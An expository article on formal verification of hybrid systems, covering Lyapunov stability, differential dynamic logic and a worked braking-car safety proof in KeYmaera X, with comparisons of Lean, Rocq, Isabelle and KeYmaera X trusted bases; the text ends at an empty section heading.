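# Machine-checked hybrid systems, control theory and Lyapunov stability

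## Hybrid systems, stability and machine-checked proofs

A hybrid system's state changes continuously, following differential equations, and also jumps at discrete events such as control decisions. Examples include a car with computer-controlled brakes, a walking robot and a living room with a thermostat. Engineers mostly want to know that such a system never does anything dangerous and that it settles down again after a disturbance. Testing and simulation examine some of the possible runs, while a correct mathematical proof covers all of them. Since these proofs are long and fiddly, some researchers now write them as code that a computer checks step by step.

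Some groups have built logics and solvers specifically for machine-checked proofs about hybrid systems. Others derive everything from large, existing general libraries of computer-checked mathematics. It is not settled which approach can handle safety proofs for cars and robots that a neural network steers.

### State, solution and controller

The state of a system is the information needed now to work out what happens next. For a car on a straight road, that is its position and speed; for a heated room, it is the temperature and whether the radiator is on. An ordinary differential equation, x' = f(x), gives the rate of change x' of the state x as a function of x. A solution, or trajectory, is a function of time that begins at a given initial state and satisfies the equation at every moment. The controller is the part of the system that selects the actions.

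Johansson's *Hybrid Control Systems* gives the example of a thermostat that should keep a room at about 19 degrees. With the radiator off, the temperature T follows T' = −T + 15 and approaches 15 degrees. With the radiator on, T follows T' = −T + 25 and approaches 25 degrees. The thermostat switches the radiator on when T falls to 18 and off when T reaches 20.

Ordinary calculus is enough to describe the temperature between switches. From 20 degrees with the radiator off, T(t) = 15 + 5e^(−t), which reaches 18 after ln(5/3), or about 0.51 units of time. Then the radiator comes on, the temperature rises as 25 − 7e^(−t), and the room is back at 20 after another 0.34. This cycle repeats forever. Neither equation alone predicts the cycle, because the controller always switches the radiator before the room gets near 15 or 25.

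Lygeros's *Lecture Notes on Hybrid Systems* describes a looser thermostat. Its heater starts warming the room somewhere between 19 and 18 degrees and stops somewhere between 21 and 22, because the radiator does not respond predictably. Many trajectories can then start from the same state, so control theorists call the model non-deterministic. This is useful in proofs because a theorem about all of those trajectories applies to every real thermostat that switches within the two ranges.

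### Safety and stability

A system is safe if it never enters a bad state. The usual way to prove safety is to find an invariant, a condition that, once true, stays true as the system runs. In Johansson's room, "T lies between 18 and 20" is an invariant because the temperature can only fall while the radiator is off and only rise while it is on, and the radiator turns on at 18 and off at 20. If the room starts in this range, it therefore never gets cold enough to freeze a pipe.

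Stability is about disturbances. An equilibrium is a state x₀ with f(x₀) = 0, so a system that starts exactly there stays there. What happens to a system that starts nearby? The standard definitions, which go back to the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, are these:

- The equilibrium x₀ is *Lyapunov stable* if for every ε > 0 there exists a δ > 0 such that every solution with ‖x(0) − x₀‖ < δ satisfies ‖x(t) − x₀‖ < ε for all t ≥ 0.
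- It is *asymptotically stable* if it is Lyapunov stable and there is also some δ₀ > 0 such that every solution starting within δ₀ of x₀ converges to x₀ as t grows.

The order of the quantifiers matters because it lets δ depend on the tolerance ε, which can be arbitrarily small. Convergence alone is not enough for asymptotic stability, since a solution might move far from the equilibrium before converging to it. Tan and Platzer (2020), in *Deductive Stability Proofs for Ordinary Differential Equations*, note that neither stability nor convergence implies the other.

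Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Lyapunov stability* uses a pendulum to illustrate the possible cases. Without friction, the equilibrium where the pendulum hangs straight down is Lyapunov stable but not asymptotically stable, because a small push leaves the pendulum making small swings forever. With friction, the swings die out and this equilibrium is asymptotically stable. The upright position is also an equilibrium, but it is unstable with or without friction.

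Safety and stability are separate properties. The thermostat keeps the room at a safe temperature even though the system has no equilibrium. Conversely, it is easy to construct a spring system that is stable but still does damage.

### The damped oscillator

Take a mass on a spring with friction. Let x be its displacement and v its velocity, in units that make all the constants equal to 1:

x' = v,  v' = −x − v.

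The term −x is the pull of the spring and −v is the friction. The same equations describe a pendulum near its lowest point, with x as the angle. They are Tan and Platzer's pendulum model with both parameters set to 1. The only equilibrium is x = v = 0.

One could solve these equations outright, but for most systems nobody can, and Lyapunov's method avoids the need. It asks for a Lyapunov function: an energy-like function that is zero at the equilibrium, positive elsewhere nearby, and never increasing along solutions. The chain rule gives its rate of change directly from the differential equation, with no solution in hand. The obvious candidate is V = x² + v², which is twice the mechanical energy:

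V' = 2x·v + 2v·(−x − v) = −2v².

This is never positive, so V never increases. V is the squared distance from the equilibrium, so a solution that starts within ε of it stays within ε. Taking δ = ε proves Lyapunov stability.

It does not prove convergence. V' is zero wherever v is zero, for instance at x = 1, v = 0, where the mass is momentarily at rest at the end of a swing. Nothing in the inequality V' ≤ 0 rules out that V levels off at some positive value. In fact it can't, because at that state v' = −1 and the mass starts moving again at once. LaSalle's principle is the theorem that turns this kind of remark into a proof. The alternative is to pick a better function. Let W = x² + xv + v². Then

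W' = (2x + v)·v + (x + 2v)·(−x − v) = −x² − xv − v² = −W.

The rate of change of W is −W, so W(t) = W(0)e^(−t). W is positive away from the equilibrium because it equals (x + v/2)² + ¾v². It also lies between one half and three halves of x² + v², so the distance from the equilibrium at time t is at most √3·e^(−t/2) times the initial distance. This bound proves Lyapunov stability, with δ = ε/√3, and exponential convergence. The drawback is that W includes a cross term, xv, with no obvious physical meaning.

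Lyapunov functions are not unique. For the same equations, Tan and Platzer use x²/2 + ((x + v)² + v²)/4, whose derivative is −(x² + v²)/2. Finding a Lyapunov function can be very hard, but checking one is algebra. Objects with this property are called certificates. In much of the research on verified control, an untrusted program searches for a certificate and a trusted program checks it.

Without a wall, a mass released from rest at x = 1 would reach about x = −0.16 before turning back, so it hits a wall at x = −0.1 even though the equilibrium is asymptotically stable. If the wall is at x = −1.1 instead, we can use V to prove that the mass never hits it, because V starts at 1 and never increases, which keeps x from going below −1. The mass also never reaches a wall at x = −0.5, but the bound from this V is too loose to prove it.

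### Solutions that last for ever

Stability is a claim about all t ≥ 0, but the argument above, like most textbooks, doesn't show that solutions exist for all t ≥ 0. Not every differential equation has such solutions.

The basic theory provides a local existence theorem, known as Cauchy–Lipschitz or Picard–Lindelöf. For an equation x' = f(x), its main hypothesis is a Lipschitz condition, which requires a constant k such that ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ k‖x − y‖ for all states x and y in some ball around the starting point. The theorem then guarantees that exactly one solution exists on some interval around the starting time. Affeldt, Ishiguro and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formal verification of tilt estimation using the Rocq prover* that this interval is usually very small, so the theorem does not cover the long-term behaviour that stability is about.

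Without the Lipschitz condition, even the local conclusion can fail. Lygeros gives the example x' = 3x^(2/3), which has infinitely many solutions starting from 0. He also gives an equation with no solution, in which x falls at unit speed when x ≥ 0 and rises at the same speed when x < 0. He compares it to a thermostat that switches at exactly 20 degrees.

A more awkward case for stability is an equation that satisfies the local theorem at every point but whose solution still breaks down in finite time. Lygeros's example is x' = 1 + x² with x(0) = 0. Its solution is tan t, which goes to infinity as t approaches π/2, about 1.57. Affeldt and colleagues give an explicit formula for the length of the interval on which their version of the theorem guarantees a solution, and for this equation the length is about 0.35 at best. One can apply the theorem repeatedly, starting each time from the end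 of the previous interval, but 1 + x² gets steeper as x grows, so the intervals get shorter and their total length never passes π/2.

Either of two extra conditions guarantees that a solution continues for all time, a property control theorists call global existence. The first is that a single Lipschitz constant holds for all states. The damped oscillator meets this condition because its equations are linear, but Affeldt and colleagues call it restrictive because typical models of physical systems do not meet it. The second is that the solution stays inside a compact set, which is a closed and bounded set when states consist of finitely many real numbers. This is enough because a solution can break down only by growing without bound.

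A Lyapunov function often supplies the bounded region. For the oscillator, V never increases, so the solution stays in the disc on which V is at most its initial value. Global existence then follows from the stability argument, which is the reverse of the order one might expect.

Definitions of stability differ in how they treat the existence of solutions for all time. Doll and Shames (2026), in *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean*, begin from the textbook version, which assumes it. Encyclopedia of Mathematics includes existence for all future time in the definition of "stable". Tan and Platzer consider only the times at which the solution exists, as do Affeldt and colleagues, who explain that global existence often cannot be established beforehand. Readers can overlook these differences on paper, but in computer-checked mathematics they produce different theorems with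 different hypotheses, and somebody has to prove that they agree.

A hybrid system's solution can also end at a finite time if it makes infinitely many jumps before then. For example, if a ball loses a fixed fraction of its speed at each bounce, every bounce is shorter than the last by the same factor, and the model performs infinitely many bounces in a finite time. Johansson's glossary calls this a Zeno execution. The state stays bounded, but the model doesn't define it at any later time.

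### Proof assistants and what one has to trust

A proof assistant is software for writing definitions, theorems and proofs as code and checking every inference. A deliberately small program called the kernel does the checking. The assistant also includes much larger programs that help people find proofs, and libraries of already checked definitions and theorems that new proofs can cite.

Mejari, Piga and Forgione (2026), in *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs*, illustrate this with a small safety theorem. A system follows the rule x_{k+1} = a·x_k, with |a| ≤ 1, and the claim is that a state starting between −r and r stays there at every step. The user types the claim, and the software displays it as a goal together with the available hypotheses. An induction command splits the goal in two. The first part, that x₀ lies in the interval, is already a hypothesis. The second is to show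 |x_{k+1}| ≤ r given |x_k| ≤ r, which follows from |a·x_k| = |a|·|x_k| ≤ |x_k|. When no goals remain, the kernel checks the finished proof in the same way whether a person or a program wrote it. Mejari and colleagues had an AI coding assistant write their code and focused on reviewing whether the statements matched the intended results.

Four such systems matter most for hybrid systems and control:

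- KeYmaera X is a prover made specially for hybrid systems; it implements differential dynamic logic (dL), a logic for stating what is true after every run, or after some run, of a program that mixes control decisions with differential equations.
- Isabelle is a general-purpose proof assistant with a substantial existing library on differential equations.
- Rocq, formerly Coq, is a general-purpose proof assistant in which several groups have proved stability theorems for robots and pendulums.
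- Lean is both a proof assistant and a programming language, and its mathematics library, Mathlib, has attracted many working mathematicians.

Strict proof checking can reveal problems in published results. Mejari and colleagues formalised a lemma from a standard textbook on estimating models from data, whose proof swaps the order of an infinite double sum. Lean requires a justification for the swap. While looking for one, they found that the lemma holds with probability one, although its wording suggests that it holds for every possible noise sequence. They also give a sequence for which it fails.

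The assurance a checked proof gives depends on its trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the claim to hold. This includes the kernel, any outside solvers, any programs that translate between tools, the definitions, and the model of the world. Doll and Shames argue for Lean because, they say, the trusted base of their library is the kernel and the definitions, whereas KeYmaera X calls outside tools such as the algebra system Mathematica. They are promoting their own library, but the difference is real. Tan and Platzer state that they assume a procedure for deciding statements about polynomial inequalities over the real numbers, and many of their proof steps end in a call to it.

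A smaller trusted base still includes the definitions and the model, and no kernel checks whether those are the right ones. Doll and Shames warn that a slight change to a definition can make a wrong statement provable. For example, if the definition of Lyapunov stability says "for some ε" instead of "for every ε", an upright pendulum with friction counts as stable. It falls over, swings for a while and comes to rest hanging down, but it stays within a bounded distance of where it began, so a large enough ε covers the whole motion. A kernel would accept the proof because it is correct under the changed definition. Library conventions can also lead to mistakes. In Lean, y/0 equals 0 for every real number y, which is harmless unless someone writes a formula with a division in it and forgets to require a nonzero denominator.

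A model can misdescribe the physical system even when every definition is correct. Tan and Platzer prove that their simplified pendulum with friction returns to rest at an exponential rate from any starting state. They add that this is not true of a real pendulum, because the equations replace sin θ with θ, which is accurate only for small angles. A real pendulum can balance upright, or spin around its pivot after a hard push, and the simplified equations describe neither.

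### When a neural network does the steering

Proving stability gets harder when the controller is learned. For the oscillator, the check that V' ≤ 0 fit on one line. If a neural network N applies an additional force, so that v' = −x − v + N(x, v), then V' gains the term 2v·N(x, v). Whether V' ≤ 0 throughout a region now depends on the network's output at infinitely many states, so testing it at a million of them does not prove the inequality.

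The neural networks going into cars are far too large to check by hand. *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート AI技術の開発から社会実装 サプライチェーンの変化まで* (2026), a sponsored report on an industry summit in 日経ビジネス電子版 Special, describes "end-to-end" driving, in which a neural network handles everything from perceiving the surroundings to planning a path and controlling the vehicle. At the summit, NVIDIA's Matt Cragun presented a driving model with 34 billion parameters, which the company compresses to about 2 billion for use in a vehicle. In NVIDIA's design, a conventional driving system runs alongside the learned one, and an arbitration layer evaluates the trajectories both propose and selects between them. This arrangement suggests that a safety proof could leave the network out. If a small component can reject every unsafe action, the proof needs to cover only that component and the physics.

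A safety proof for a self-driving car must include the road in its model. In November 2026 California banned Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, from the state's freeways after its cars had entered work zones. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reported this with the words "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then "temporarily restricted freeway operations" across the United States, according to Digital Journal's *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (2026). A proof that a car always brakes in time for the vehicle ahead would not have ruled out these incursions. A theorem that did so would need a definition of a work zone and an assumption about how reliably the car's sensors recognise one.

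## A braking car in KeYmaera X

A proof that a car always brakes in time for an obstacle is short enough to go through in full, and it uses most of differential dynamic logic. André Platzer introduced this logic in 2007. KeYmaera X, the current prover for it, replaced KeYmaera in 2015. The car example below comes from *How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera* (Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues, 2015), written for users of the older prover, which uses the same logic.

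### Hybrid programs and the two modalities

In dL, a hybrid system takes the form of a hybrid program. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, builds all such programs from six kinds of statement:

| Statement | Effect |
|---|---|
| x := e | gives x the value of e instantly |
| ?Q | continues if the condition Q is true, and otherwise discards the run |
| {x' = f(x) & Q} | follows the differential equation for any length of time, including zero, as long as Q stays true |
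| α ∪ β | runs either α or β |
| α; β | runs α and then β |
| α* | repeats α any number of times, including zero |

A program does not specify which side of α ∪ β runs, how many times a loop repeats or when a differential equation stops. One program can therefore describe many behaviours, like the looser thermostat in the previous section.

The formulas of dL are those of ordinary logic over the real numbers, plus two modalities. The box formula [α]P is true in a state if P is true after every run of α from that state. The diamond formula ⟨α⟩P is true if P is true after at least one run. For most models, if P is true after every run, it is also true at every moment during a run, because a differential equation may stop at any time. If the car were ever past the obstacle, some run would end at that moment.

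A typical safety claim has the form P → [α]R, which means that if P is true at the start, R is true after every run of α. Modalities can also go inside quantifiers and other modalities. *Hybrid Dynamical Systems Logic and Its Refinements* (Platzer, 2024) uses this nesting to write Lyapunov stability as a single formula.

### The model

Let x be the car's position, v its velocity and m the position of the obstacle. The car can accelerate at A or brake at b. Its controller runs at least once every T seconds.

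ctrl ≡ (?Safe; a := A) ∪ (?v = 0; a := 0) ∪ (a := −b)

drive ≡ t := 0; {x' = v, v' = a, t' = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ T}

car ≡ (ctrl; drive)*

The controller may accelerate if the condition Safe holds, may stand still if the car has already stopped, and may always brake. Then the car moves with the chosen acceleration until the clock t reaches T at the latest, and the loop starts again. The claim to prove is

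v ≥ 0 ∧ A ≥ 0 ∧ b > 0 ∧ T > 0 ∧ v² ≤ 2b(m − x) → [car] x ≤ m.

The last assumption, v² ≤ 2b(m − x), means that the car starts far enough away to stop by braking.

This controller is a control envelope, a nondeterministic description of the permitted actions. It can brake when it doesn't need to, and the proof covers that case. Quesel and colleagues widen the envelope in a later version, where the controller picks any real number as its acceleration and a test discards choices outside the range from −b to A. The condition Safe stays the same, and a single proof covers every controller that follows these rules.

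The model includes the constraint v ≥ 0 because brakes do not push a car backwards. This constraint is also why the model needs the option of standing still. Without that option, a stopped car too close to the obstacle to accelerate could only brake. Its velocity would then have to go negative immediately, which the constraint forbids, so no further time could pass in the model.

Constraints like this can ruin a proof without anyone noticing, because the model excludes every run that would violate them. Quesel and colleagues give the example of a cruise control that must keep the velocity at or below a set value. Their first model puts "velocity at most the set value" into the constraint on the differential equation, so that the controller runs when the car reaches that speed. The safety proof then succeeds even for a controller that always accelerates, since the constraint has already removed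 every run in which the car goes too fast. They fix this by letting the motion continue above the set value in the model, and then proving that the controller never lets the car exceed it. In the braking car, t ≤ T is a more legitimate assumption. It means that the computer and sensors respond within T seconds, which someone has to check on the hardware.

### How much room the car needs

A car braking at b from velocity v stops after v/b seconds and covers v²/(2b) on the way. That distance is not enough for the test Safe, because a controller that chooses to accelerate may not get another turn for T seconds. In that time the car covers v·T + A·T²/2 and reaches velocity v + A·T. Stopping from there takes another (v + A·T)²/(2b). Adding the two distances and rearranging gives

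v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(A·T²/2 + T·v),

and Safe is the condition that x plus this distance is at most m.

Suppose a car is travelling at v = 20 m/s, can brake at b = 5 m/s² and accelerate at A = 2 m/s², and has a controller that acts at least every T = 0.5 s. If it brakes at once, it stops in 40 m. If it first accelerates for half a second, it covers 10.25 m and reaches 21 m/s, then needs another 44.1 m to stop, for a total of 54.35 m. At 50 m from the obstacle the car is still safe, but the controller has to start braking because it may be too late the next time it acts.

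The delay adds 14.35 m at this speed and 28.35 m at 40 m/s. Quesel and colleagues point out that no fixed safety margin works for every speed.

They also describe how to find such a condition when nobody can derive it by hand. They set Safe to "true", drop the loop, and try to prove the resulting claim, which is obviously false. The proof gets stuck, and one of the formulas left unproved is the missing braking condition, slightly rearranged. KeYmaera can also produce a counterexample. In theirs, a car starts 23 units before a stop sign with velocity 986 and is 75.79 units past it after a tenth of a time unit. The car is unrealistic, but the assumptions allow it.

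### The proof

The program is a loop, so the proof needs a loop invariant J. The proof must show that J holds at the start, that one round of the loop preserves J, and that J implies x ≤ m.

The obvious candidate for J, x ≤ m, fails because a car one metre from the obstacle at 20 m/s satisfies it but will soon violate it. In their slides for *KeYmaera X Tutorial*, Fulton, Mitsch and Platzer (2016) try this candidate anyway and examine what remains to be proved. For a braking car, the remaining condition is v² ≤ 2b(m − x), which becomes the new J. It is one of the assumptions, so it holds at the start. It implies x ≤ m because v² is never negative and b is positive.

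What remains is the single round, J → [ctrl; drive]J. Four axioms take the program apart:

- [α; β]P ↔ [α][β]P
- [α ∪ β]P ↔ [α]P ∧ [β]P
- [?Q]P ↔ (Q → P)
- [x := e]p(x) ↔ p(e)

Each axiom replaces a claim about a program with equivalent claims about smaller programs. The choice axiom splits the controller into its options, the test axiom turns Safe into an assumption, and the assignment axiom replaces a with A, 0 or −b. This leaves three claims about plain differential equations, one for each option. The assumptions on A, b and T carry over because the program never changes their values.

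The next axiom replaces a differential equation with its solution and a quantifier over time. While braking, after s seconds the car has velocity v − bs and position x + vs − bs²/2, so J must hold for those values:

(v − bs)² ≤ 2b(m − x − vs + bs²/2).

When expanded, both sides contain −2bvs + b²s². Cancelling these terms leaves v² ≤ 2b(m − x), which is J again. If the car is standing still, J continues to hold because neither x nor v changes.

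For acceleration the requirement is

(v + As)² ≤ 2b(m − x − vs − As²/2) for every s from 0 to T.

The left side grows with s and the right side shrinks, so the hardest case is s = T. At s = T the inequality is Safe multiplied by 2b and rearranged, so it follows from the controller's test.

KeYmaera X passes the inequality to a program for real quantifier elimination (the decision procedure for polynomial inequalities mentioned in the previous section) rather than looking for the hardest case. The finished proof holds for every speed, braking power, acceleration and reaction time that meets the assumptions, not only for the values 20 and 5.

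A car that never moves would also satisfy the safety property. Fulton and colleagues therefore add a diamond formula, ∀p ∃m ⟨car⟩ x ≥ p, which means that for any point p on the road, there is an obstacle position m for which some run of the car reaches p.

### Differential invariants

The solution step works for the car because its solutions are polynomials in time. The solutions of the previous section's damped oscillator, x' = v, v' = −x − v, contain exponentials, sines and cosines, and no algorithm can decide arithmetic that includes all three.

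A differential invariant avoids the solution. To prove that a condition stays true along x' = f(x), differentiate both sides of it, put f(x) in place of x', and check that the resulting relation holds wherever the motion is allowed to go. Qian and Platzer (2026) set out this rule and the related ones in *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability*. For the oscillator, take the claim

x² + v² ≤ r² → [{x' = v, v' = −x − v}] x² + v² ≤ r².

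The left side of the inequality is the function V from the previous section, whose derivative along these equations is −2v², and r² has derivative zero. The remaining goal, −2v² ≤ 0, contains neither time nor a solution and is true for every v. The same method shortens the car proof. While the car brakes, v² and 2b(m − x) both change at the rate −2bv, so the inequality between them continues to hold.

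Sometimes the derivative has the right sign only because of another fact. Suppose a car starts with v ≥ 0 and follows x' = v and v' = A, where A ≥ 0, and we want to prove that it never goes behind its starting point. The proof needs v to stay nonnegative, but the equations alone allow negative v. With a differential cut, we first prove that v ≥ 0 is an invariant, which is easy because v' = A ≥ 0. We then add v ≥ 0 to the constraint on the differential equation and prove the original claim under the stronger constraint. A cut never removes a run, because it requires a proof that every run already satisfies the new constraint. In the faulty cruise control, someone strengthened a constraint without such a proof.

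Differential ghosts are stranger. In the previous section, W = x² + xv + v² had the rate of change −W along the oscillator. An oscillator in motion therefore never comes completely to rest, because W shrinks exponentially and never reaches zero. The rule for differential invariants cannot prove W > 0 directly, since W is decreasing. So add a new variable y with the equation y' = y/2, and choose its starting value so that W·y² = 1. Then

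(W·y²)' = −W·y² + W·2y·(y/2) = 0.

The variable y doesn't correspond to anything in the spring or the mass. It grows exactly fast enough to offset W's shrinking, so the product stays at 1 forever and W can never be zero.

A ghost whose solution breaks down in finite time, such as one with y' = 1 + y², would end every run of the enlarged system early, making claims about later times vacuously true. The logic therefore only admits ghosts with equations linear in y, whose solutions last as long as those of the original system.

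### What the logic can prove

With these rules, dL can prove or disprove that any condition made up of polynomial equations and inequalities is an invariant of a differential equation with polynomial right-hand sides. Platzer and Yong Kiam Tan proved this completeness result, which Platzer's 2024 survey summarises.

For example, an equation e = 0 stays true exactly when e and all its derivatives along the differential equation are initially zero. For polynomials, it is enough to check a finite number of derivatives, and that number can be computed. In the oscillator, x = 0 is not an invariant because the derivative of x is v, and the mass may be moving. If v is also zero, all further derivatives are zero and the mass stays at rest.

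The theorem is about checking a given invariant. Finding one is a separate problem, for which KeYmaera X includes a search tool called Pegasus. For hybrid programs with loops, no algorithm can find a proof of every true safety claim. Platzer has shown that dL is relatively complete, meaning that every valid dL formula has a proof if one may assume all the true facts about differential equations. The proof may still need an invariant that no polynomial formula can express. Platzer's 2019 overview adds that computations can also become too large in practice, and then a user who understands the design has to help.

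### The kernel and the solvers outside it

*KeYmaera X*, the 2015 paper by Fulton, Mitsch and colleagues that introduced the prover, reports a kernel of about 1,700 lines of Scala code. Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's *KeYmaera X Theorem Prover for Hybrid Systems* now gives about 2,000. The tutorial slides estimate that almost 66,000 lines had to be correct in the older KeYmaera.

Much of the saving comes from uniform substitution, which Platzer (2015) worked out in *A Uniform Substitution Calculus for Differential Dynamic Logic*. Logicians usually state an axiom as a pattern with conditions attached, such as P → [α]P, provided that α changes no variable in P. This pattern allows the step from b > 0 to [car] b > 0, but not the step from x ≤ m to [car] x ≤ m, which would bypass the braking proof. A prover built on patterns needs correct code for the conditions of every axiom. In KeYmaera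 X, each axiom is a single fixed formula with placeholder symbols, and one general procedure replaces the placeholders and blocks any replacement that would cause a clash of variables. The subtle code is therefore written only once, and the axioms, 49 of them in the 2015 version, are stored as data that a person can compare with the textbook.

Writing proofs in such small steps is tedious, so users work with tactics, which are programs that combine kernel steps into larger ones, such as "do induction on this loop" or "solve this differential equation". Tactics are outside the kernel and can be complex or contain bugs. Only the kernel can create the objects that count as proved facts, so a bad tactic may fail or run forever but can't prove a false theorem.

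The small kernel has two limits. First, it assumes axioms about differential equations, whereas a general proof assistant derives such facts from more basic mathematics. Fulton and colleagues acknowledge that the axioms cannot be proved within KeYmaera X, though Platzer and others have since checked their soundness in Isabelle and Coq. The second, more serious limit is that KeYmaera X leaves arithmetic to Mathematica, a commercial product, or to Z3, an automated solver from Microsoft. When the solver returns "true", KeYmaera X records the statement as a lemma, and the kernel cannot detect whether that result is wrong.

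The trusted base of a typical KeYmaera X proof is therefore about 2,000 lines of code plus a very large program, which users cannot inspect if it is Mathematica. This matters little for the braking car, because a person can check the final inequalities by hand with a few lines of school algebra. In a large model, a person often can't check them.

KeYmaera X reduces this risk by keeping the arithmetic lemmas with the proof, so a user can check them with a second solver or list them openly as assumptions. For statements that hold for all values of their variables, a solver can also supply a polynomial identity as a witness, which is easy to verify. According to Platzer's overview, this works in practice only for problems of medium complexity. Some decision procedures produce a full proof of each answer, but they can handle only a few variables, and only the older KeYmaera used them. For hard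 problems, users today therefore mostly have to trust the solver or go without a proof.

### Trains, aircraft and robots

The best-known train proof uses the car's invariant. In the European Train Control System, a radio centre sets a limit on how far each train may go. Symbolaris' *Differential Dynamic Logic for Hybrid Systems*, an overview page for the logic, states the safety property as v² ≤ 2b(m − z) → [train] z ≤ m, where z is the train's position and m is that limit. Researchers have also used KeYmaera X on a train control model of the US Federal Railroad Administration, on obstacle avoidance for ground robots, and on ACAS X, the collision avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration developed to advise pilots.

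These are substantial systems, but the results are about models of them. KeYmaera X can generate monitors that compare a running system with its model.

KeYmaera X is being maintained more than rapidly expanded. LS-Lab (2025), the group that publishes it, released version 5.1.2 on 3 July 2025, which fixed a problem with locating recent versions of Mathematica and an error when proving the same lemma repeatedly from the command line.

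People still use KeYmaera X for new work. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) models part of Autoware, an open-source driving system, as a controller and a vehicle in a loop, much like the braking car. The paper covers safety and progress along a route, and it uses Wolfram Engine, which shares its core with Mathematica, for the arithmetic. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (2026) applies language models to the same kind of problem. In one of its logs, KeYmaera X 5.1.2 runs a proof script that specifies a loop invariant and uses Z3 for the arithmetic.

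KeYmaera X has also fallen behind on arithmetic. Some fast numerical tools enclose the solutions of a differential equation, over a fixed period of time, in a polynomial plus an error interval. Qian and Platzer wanted to check these enclosures. They showed that dL can prove every enclosure that passes the standard mathematical test, and wrote a checker in KeYmaera X without changing its kernel. On one chemistry benchmark, the checker took 459 seconds to check the first 10 of 10,001 steps. On most other problems it couldn't finish a single step in reasonable time, mainly because each calculation on concrete numbers went through Z3 or Mathematica.

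Qian and Platzer therefore wrote a second checker in Lean, on top of a formalisation of dL. It checked all 10,001 steps in 103 seconds. Across 17 sets of results from three well-known tools, it accepted all eight from Ariadne and rejected all nine from Flow* and JuliaReach. A rejection means that the justification for an enclosure fails, though the enclosure itself may still be correct. Qian and Platzer used what they found to construct other problems on which the enclosures were wrong.

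The Lean checker gains speed by running as a compiled program instead of producing a proof for Lean's kernel to check, so its users have to trust Lean's compiler. They no longer have to trust Mathematica or the numerical tools, and the logic is still dL.

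## Lyapunov stability proved in differential dynamic logic

The braking proof was about safety, but the same logic can state stability. For a fixed ε and δ, "a solution that starts within δ of the equilibrium stays within ε of it" is a safety claim, and quantifiers in front do the rest. For the damped oscillator, Lyapunov stability is the formula

∀ε>0 ∃δ>0 ∀x ∀v (x² + v² < δ² → [{x' = v, v' = −x − v}] x² + v² < ε²).

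Tan and Platzer use this formula for any system x' = f(x) with an equilibrium at the origin. They compare squared distances because dL terms are polynomials and can't contain square roots. A change of coordinates moves any other equilibrium to the origin, and they prove that step in dL too.

### Convergence as a formula

A solution converges to the origin if, for every ε, there is a moment after which it stays within ε. "There is a moment" becomes a diamond and "after which it stays" becomes a box:

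∃δ>0 ∀x (‖x‖ < δ → ∀ε>0 ⟨x' = f(x)⟩[x' = f(x)] ‖x‖ < ε).

Here x stands for all the state variables together. Tan and Platzer call an equilibrium with this property attractive. It is asymptotically stable if both formulas hold.

The box inside the diamond is awkward to prove, so they show in dL that it isn't needed for a Lyapunov stable equilibrium. Stability gives a δ for each ε such that a solution that comes within δ of the origin stays within ε from then on. It is therefore enough to prove that the solution comes within any given distance of the origin at some time.

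### From a Lyapunov function to a proof

Tan and Platzer derive two main proof rules. Both require f(0) = 0, V(0) = 0 and some γ > 0 such that V is positive at every nonzero state within γ of the origin. The origin is Lyapunov stable if V' ≤ 0 at those states, and asymptotically stable if V' < 0 at those states.

The argument for Lyapunov stability goes as follows, for a given ε:

1. Shrink γ, if necessary, so that it is at most ε.
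2. On the sphere ‖x‖ = γ, V is positive. The sphere is closed and bounded and V is continuous, so V has a minimum k on it, and k > 0.
3. Since V(0) = 0, there is a δ < γ such that V < k at every state within δ of the origin.
4. A solution that starts within δ starts with V < k, and V can't increase while the solution is inside the sphere. To get out, the solution would have to cross the sphere, where V ≥ k. So it stays inside.

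A textbook justifies the minimum in step 2 with a theorem of analysis. In dL, steps 2 and 3 together become the formula

∃k (∀x (‖x‖² = γ² → V ≥ k) ∧ ∃δ (0 < δ < γ ∧ ∀x (‖x‖² < δ² → V < k))).

This formula contains no differential equation, so real quantifier elimination can decide it if V is a polynomial. Step 4 uses the differential invariants and cuts from the previous section.

To prove convergence, suppose a solution stayed forever in the shell between distances ε and γ from the origin. The shell is closed and bounded, so if V' is negative there, V' is at most −p for some p > 0. V would then fall by at least p per unit of time and eventually become negative, which is impossible. So the solution must leave the shell. Stability prevents it from leaving outwards, so it comes within ε of the origin.

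Leaving out V(0) = 0 makes the rules unsound. For example, nonzero solutions of x' = x move away from 0, yet V = 1 − x² is positive near 0 and its derivative along those solutions is −2x², which is negative.

### The oscillator again

The function V = x² + v² satisfies the rule for Lyapunov stability, with k = γ² and any δ < γ. It does not satisfy the rule for asymptotic stability, because V' = −2v² is zero wherever v = 0, not only at the origin.

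W = x² + xv + v² satisfies both rules, since W' = −W. On the circle of radius γ around the origin, W reaches its minimum, k = γ²/2, at the points where x = −v. W is at most 3/2 of the squared distance from the origin, so it is below k at every point whose distance from the origin is less than δ = γ/√3.

The shell argument gives a poor estimate of how long convergence takes. For γ = 1, W starts below 0.5 and falls by at least 0.005 per unit of time in the shell, so the oscillator takes at most 100 units of time to come within 0.1 of rest. The exponential bound from the first section gives 4.6.

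Tan and Platzer therefore have a separate rule for exponential stability. dL can express the decaying exponential without an exponential function by adding a variable y:

[y := α²‖x‖²; {x' = f(x), y' = −2βy}] ‖x‖² ≤ y.

The rule requires positive rational constants k₁, k₂ and k₃ with k₁²‖x‖² ≤ V ≤ k₂²‖x‖² and V' ≤ −2k₃V, and gives α = k₂/k₁ and β = k₃. For W, the constants k₁ = 7/10, k₂ = 5/4 and k₃ = 1/2 work. The resulting bound on the distance is about 1.79·e^(−t/2) times the initial distance. This is slightly worse than the exact factor √3, which is irrational and so cannot be a ratio of rational constants.

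These proofs can keep physical constants as symbols. For the pendulum θ' = ω, ω' = −aθ − bω, Tan and Platzer use a single Lyapunov function whose derivative is −b(aθ² + ω²)/2. This proves Lyapunov stability for all a > 0 and b ≥ 0, and asymptotic stability when there is friction (b > 0).

### Case studies in KeYmaera X

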